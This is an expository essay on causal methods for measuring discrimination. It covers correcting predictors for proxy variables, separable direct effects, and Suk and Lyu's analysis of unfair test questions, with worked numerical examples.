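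The objection is much weaker against studies of variation within a group. Kricheli Katz and colleagues set out to measure the effect of skin tone, so they don't need it to stand for the whole of race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, by Youmi Suk and Weicong Lyu, draws the same distinction. It studies the effect of one component, whereas Weinberger uses signals to study the effect of the attribute itself. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the whole attribute from its components still needs a rule connecting them. The alignment that Mossé and colleagues use, which states which combinations of features make up a race or gender, is one such rule.

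### Correcting a predictor for a proxy

Machine-learning researchers have also turned to proxies to avoid intervening on race. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a proxy as an effect of the sensitive attribute that we think should not influence a prediction, such as a name or the language a family speaks at home. With P for the proxy and R for the prediction, there is no proxy discrimination if

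P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for any two values p and p′. In words, setting the proxy to a different value must not change the distribution of predictions. The attribute keeps whatever value it has.

The hiring example shows how to meet this condition. Suppose that 6 of the 10 points that group members lose in qualifications come from living in a district with bad schools, and the other 4 come from elsewhere. P is 1 for people who live in the district and 0 for everyone else, A is group membership, X is the qualification score and N is everything else that affects it:

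X = 60 − 4A − 6P + N

The employer wants a score of the form R = X + λP and has to choose λ. Simply ignoring the address, with λ = 0, is not enough, because the district has already lowered X. Setting P to p and substituting for X gives

R = 60 − 4A + N + (λ − 6)p.

The last term disappears if λ = 6, so the corrected score is X + 6P. An applicant from the group who lives in the district and has a qualification score of 58 now gets 64. If she had lived elsewhere, her qualification score would have been 64 with no correction, so her final score would have been the same.

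The correction never changes A, but the analyst still needs to know it. Suppose there are as many members of the group as non-members, and 80 per cent of members and 20 per cent of non-members live in the district. Residents then score 8.4 points less than non-residents on average, 6 because of the district and 2.4 because more of them are members, who lose 4 points wherever they live. An employer who added 8.4 points to residents' scores would be adding 2.4 too many. To get 6, the analyst has to compare residents with non-residents in the same group. A is an ordinary confounder in this comparison, a role that even Holland could accept. If other things affect both where people live and how they score, the analyst has to adjust for those as well.

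The attribute still affects the corrected score, since group members average 56 and others 60. The benevolent viewpoint, as Kilbertus and colleagues call it, permits this because it allows every influence of the attribute except those that pass through a proxy. The sceptical viewpoint forbids every influence except those that pass through a resolving variable, which is one that the attribute affects in a way we accept as fair. Some people accept choice of department in this way in the Berkeley case. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if any causal path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

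Removing unresolved discrimination again requires intervening on the attribute itself, which proxies were meant to avoid. If the employer regards the district as a resolving variable, the 4 points need correcting, and the score becomes X + 4A. The test is now whether R would change if somebody set A to another value while the district kept its usual distribution. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that comparing actual members with actual non-members gives the same answer if nothing in the graph causes A, but that assumption seemed hard to defend for race.

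They also prove that group statistics cannot in general reveal unresolved discrimination, by constructing two causal graphs that produce identical data although only one contains it. Makhlouf and colleagues note that both criteria depend on having the right graph. The criteria also depend on how people label the variables. An employer who calls the district a proxy adds 6 points for living there, while one who calls it a resolving variable adds 4 points for belonging to the group.

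### Treatments whose parts always come together

A path-specific test gives the attribute two values at once, which nobody can do to a real person. In 2010, while considering an example from Pearl in which a manufacturer removes the nicotine from cigarettes, the statisticians James Robins and Thomas Richardson found a way to ask a similar question about a change people could make. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) develops the idea.

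Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other substances in a cigarette cause heart attacks without affecting blood pressure. A is smoking, N is exposure to nicotine and O is exposure to the other substances. In existing data the three are always equal, because smokers get everything and non-smokers get nothing. But a nicotine-free cigarette would set N to 0 and O to 1. The separable direct effect of smoking is the effect of the other substances with nicotine absent:

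E[Y(n = 0, o = 1)] − E[Y(n = 0, o = 0)]

More generally, a treatment may have one component, a_Y, that affects the outcome directly and another, a_M, that affects it through the mediator. The direct effect is then E[Y(a_Y = 1, a_M)] − E[Y(a_Y = 0, a_M)], with a_M held at either 0 or 1.

Nobody in the data has smoked a nicotine-free cigarette, but under the assumptions we can work out the result. These invented figures are for a hypothetical trial that randomly assigned people to quit smoking or continue.

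| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high blood pressure | 40% | 20% |
| Heart attacks among those with high blood pressure | 10% | 8% |
| Heart attacks among the rest | 5% | 3% |
| Heart attacks overall | 7% | 4% |

People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes should have the blood pressure of non-smokers and, at any given blood pressure, the heart-attack rate of smokers. With M for blood pressure, the formula is

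E[Y(n = 0, o = 1)] = Σ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | A = 0),

summed over m. This gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 per cent. The separable direct effect is therefore 6 − 4 = 2 percentage points, and nicotine accounts for the remaining point of the difference between smokers and non-smokers.

The calculation is the same as for the older kind of direct effect, but somebody could check the result. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can assign them at random, and if the heart-attack rate isn't 6 per cent, at least one assumption is wrong. As in other mediation methods, an unrecorded factor that affects both blood pressure and heart attacks, such as stress, would bias the estimate, as *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) explains. Robins and colleagues present their approach as compatible with "no causation without manipulation",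 which makes it attractive for attributes that nobody can assign.

### Basketball and bicycles

Suk and Lyu apply separable effects to unfair test questions. Test makers look for differential item functioning, which means that people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. With Y = 1 for a correct answer, θ for ability and a and a′ for two groups, it occurs if

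P(Y = 1 | θ, A = a) ≠ P(Y = 1 | θ, A = a′).

This is a statistical pattern, so it tells a test maker that something may be wrong with a question but not what.

In 1987, a mathematics question about basketball produced the largest gap between the sexes on the SAT, the American college entrance test. About 27 per cent more boys than girls got it right. Asking how a girl would have answered had she been a boy raises the usual difficulties of intervening on gender. Suk and Lyu instead ask how she would have answered with a boy's exposure to sport. They assume that gender and exposure coincided perfectly in the 1980s data, but exposure could easily have varied separately from gender. For example, researchers could give some students a short lesson on the rules of basketball and others an irrelevant lesson.

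A question on New York's 2019 Regents algebra exam required students to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. Being an English-language learner could make this harder, and it could also lower algebra ability, because students learn less from lessons they can't follow. Suk and Lyu therefore split this attribute into two components. English vocabulary affects the answer directly, which is unfair in an algebra test. Understanding of lessons in English affects the answer only through algebra ability, which an algebra test should measure. An experiment could change vocabulary by teaching the prefixes "bi-" and "tri-" before the exam, and change understanding by giving students a mathematics teacher who speaks their first language. The question is unfair if, among students who would have the same algebra ability, changing only the vocabulary component changes the chance of a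 correct answer.

Suk and Lyu use these two questions only to explain the method, and do not estimate effects for them. They tested the method on simulated data, using one procedure for cases like basketball, where the groups have equal ability, and another for cases like bicycles, where their abilities differ. The simulated bias would raise a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer to 62 per cent.

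| Test-takers | Equal ability: false alarms | Equal ability: bias found | Unequal ability: false alarms | Unequal ability: bias found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 46.8% | 0.2% | 12.6% |
| 2,000 | 3.8% | 79.4% | 0.4% | 33.8% |
| 4,000 | 2.8% | 97.4% | 0.2% | 78.0% |

Both procedures rarely raise false alarms, but the one for unequal ability misses most biased questions unless the sample is large. These figures assume that the analyst knows each person's true ability. Results were similar when the researchers estimated ability from 60 other questions, and differed more when they used only 30. The simulation also assumed that the attribute and its components always coincide, so it can't show whether they do in real people.

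Suk and Lyu used real data from a 12-question mathematics test taken by 2,200 adults living in the United States. They examined a question about a taxi fare that used the word "quarter" and one about book sales that used "dozen". Adjusting for income and college education, they found that English vocabulary affected the answers to both (p = 0.003 and p = 0.012). Two traditional methods flagged the same questions, but the new method added an explanation.

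This example gives that explanation only weak support, because it doesn't test whether an attribute nobody can change splits into parts that people can change. The attribute was English-language background, but Suk and Lyu measured it by whether a person scored at least half marks on a vocabulary test, so in effect they studied vocabulary directly. A native speaker with a poor vocabulary would count as having a weak English background. The result is reasonable evidence that people with smaller vocabularies do worse on these two questions than their mathematical ability would predict.

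### When the parts never come apart

If gender and exposure to sport always coincide, the data contain no girls with a boy's exposure. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) applies separable effects to a similar problem in medicine, where researchers want to separate the harm caused by an operation from the harm caused by the anaesthetic. In the basketball case, Suk and Lyu's formula for the effect of exposure is identical to the standard formula for the effect of gender among people of equal ability, and only the interpretation differs. An analyst who believed confidence explained the gap could relabel the same column "confidence" and get the same number. Robins and colleagues warn that anyone can create artificial components by copying the treatment, and that the copies will trivially show the statistical pattern the theory requires.

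Many girls played basketball in the 1980s, and many boys didn't. Suppose that exposure to basketball raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, and that 80 per cent of boys and 20 per cent of girls have it. The gap between boys and girls is then 12 points, and an analyst who assumes that gender and exposure coincide would report 12 as the effect of exposure instead of 20. Suk and Lyu defend the assumption with the bundle-of-sticks view, arguing that if gender consists partly of typical experiences, the two go together by definition. That may be true of gender as a social category, but not every girl has the typical experience. It would be better to ask students whether they play, so that the analyst could compare girls who do with girls who don't. Suk and Lyu agree that researchers who observe the components separately should use a different analysis.

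Leaving out a component causes a different error. Suk and Lyu assume that, apart from algebra, only exposure to sport could make boys and girls answer the basketball question differently. If girls also gave up sooner on questions that seemed meant for boys, the formula would count that as an effect of exposure too. A trial could reveal the mistake. If the lesson on basketball closed only 7 points of a 12-point gap, the other 5 might be due to a missing component, or ten minutes of instruction might be a poor substitute for years of playing.

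The bicycle question is more vulnerable, because its two components have to work separately. A student who doesn't know common English words will probably also learn less algebra from lessons in English, so changing her vocabulary could change her ability as well. Anxiety about working in English could also both slow her learning and lower her test score. Ordinary mediation analysis has the same difficulty with confounders that the attribute itself affects, and *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) shows that separable effects have it too.

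People also disagree about which parts belong to the attribute. Charles Green, a psychologist who favors treating race as a bundle of sticks, argues in a blog post of the same name that Sen and Wasow left out one of the most important, the experience of discrimination. His case is good in health research, where the stress of being treated badly may explain some of the health gap between Black and White Americans. But a researcher who includes discrimination in the bundle can't then treat it as an effect of race, which is what most researchers studying hiring or policing want to measure.

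For test questions, the corresponding dispute is about which differences between test takers should count toward their scores. Suk and Lyu recommend revising the question about books because knowing the word "dozen" is a matter of vocabulary. A test maker could accept all their statistics and still leave the question as it is, if they think that knowing a dozen means twelve is part of being good with numbers.
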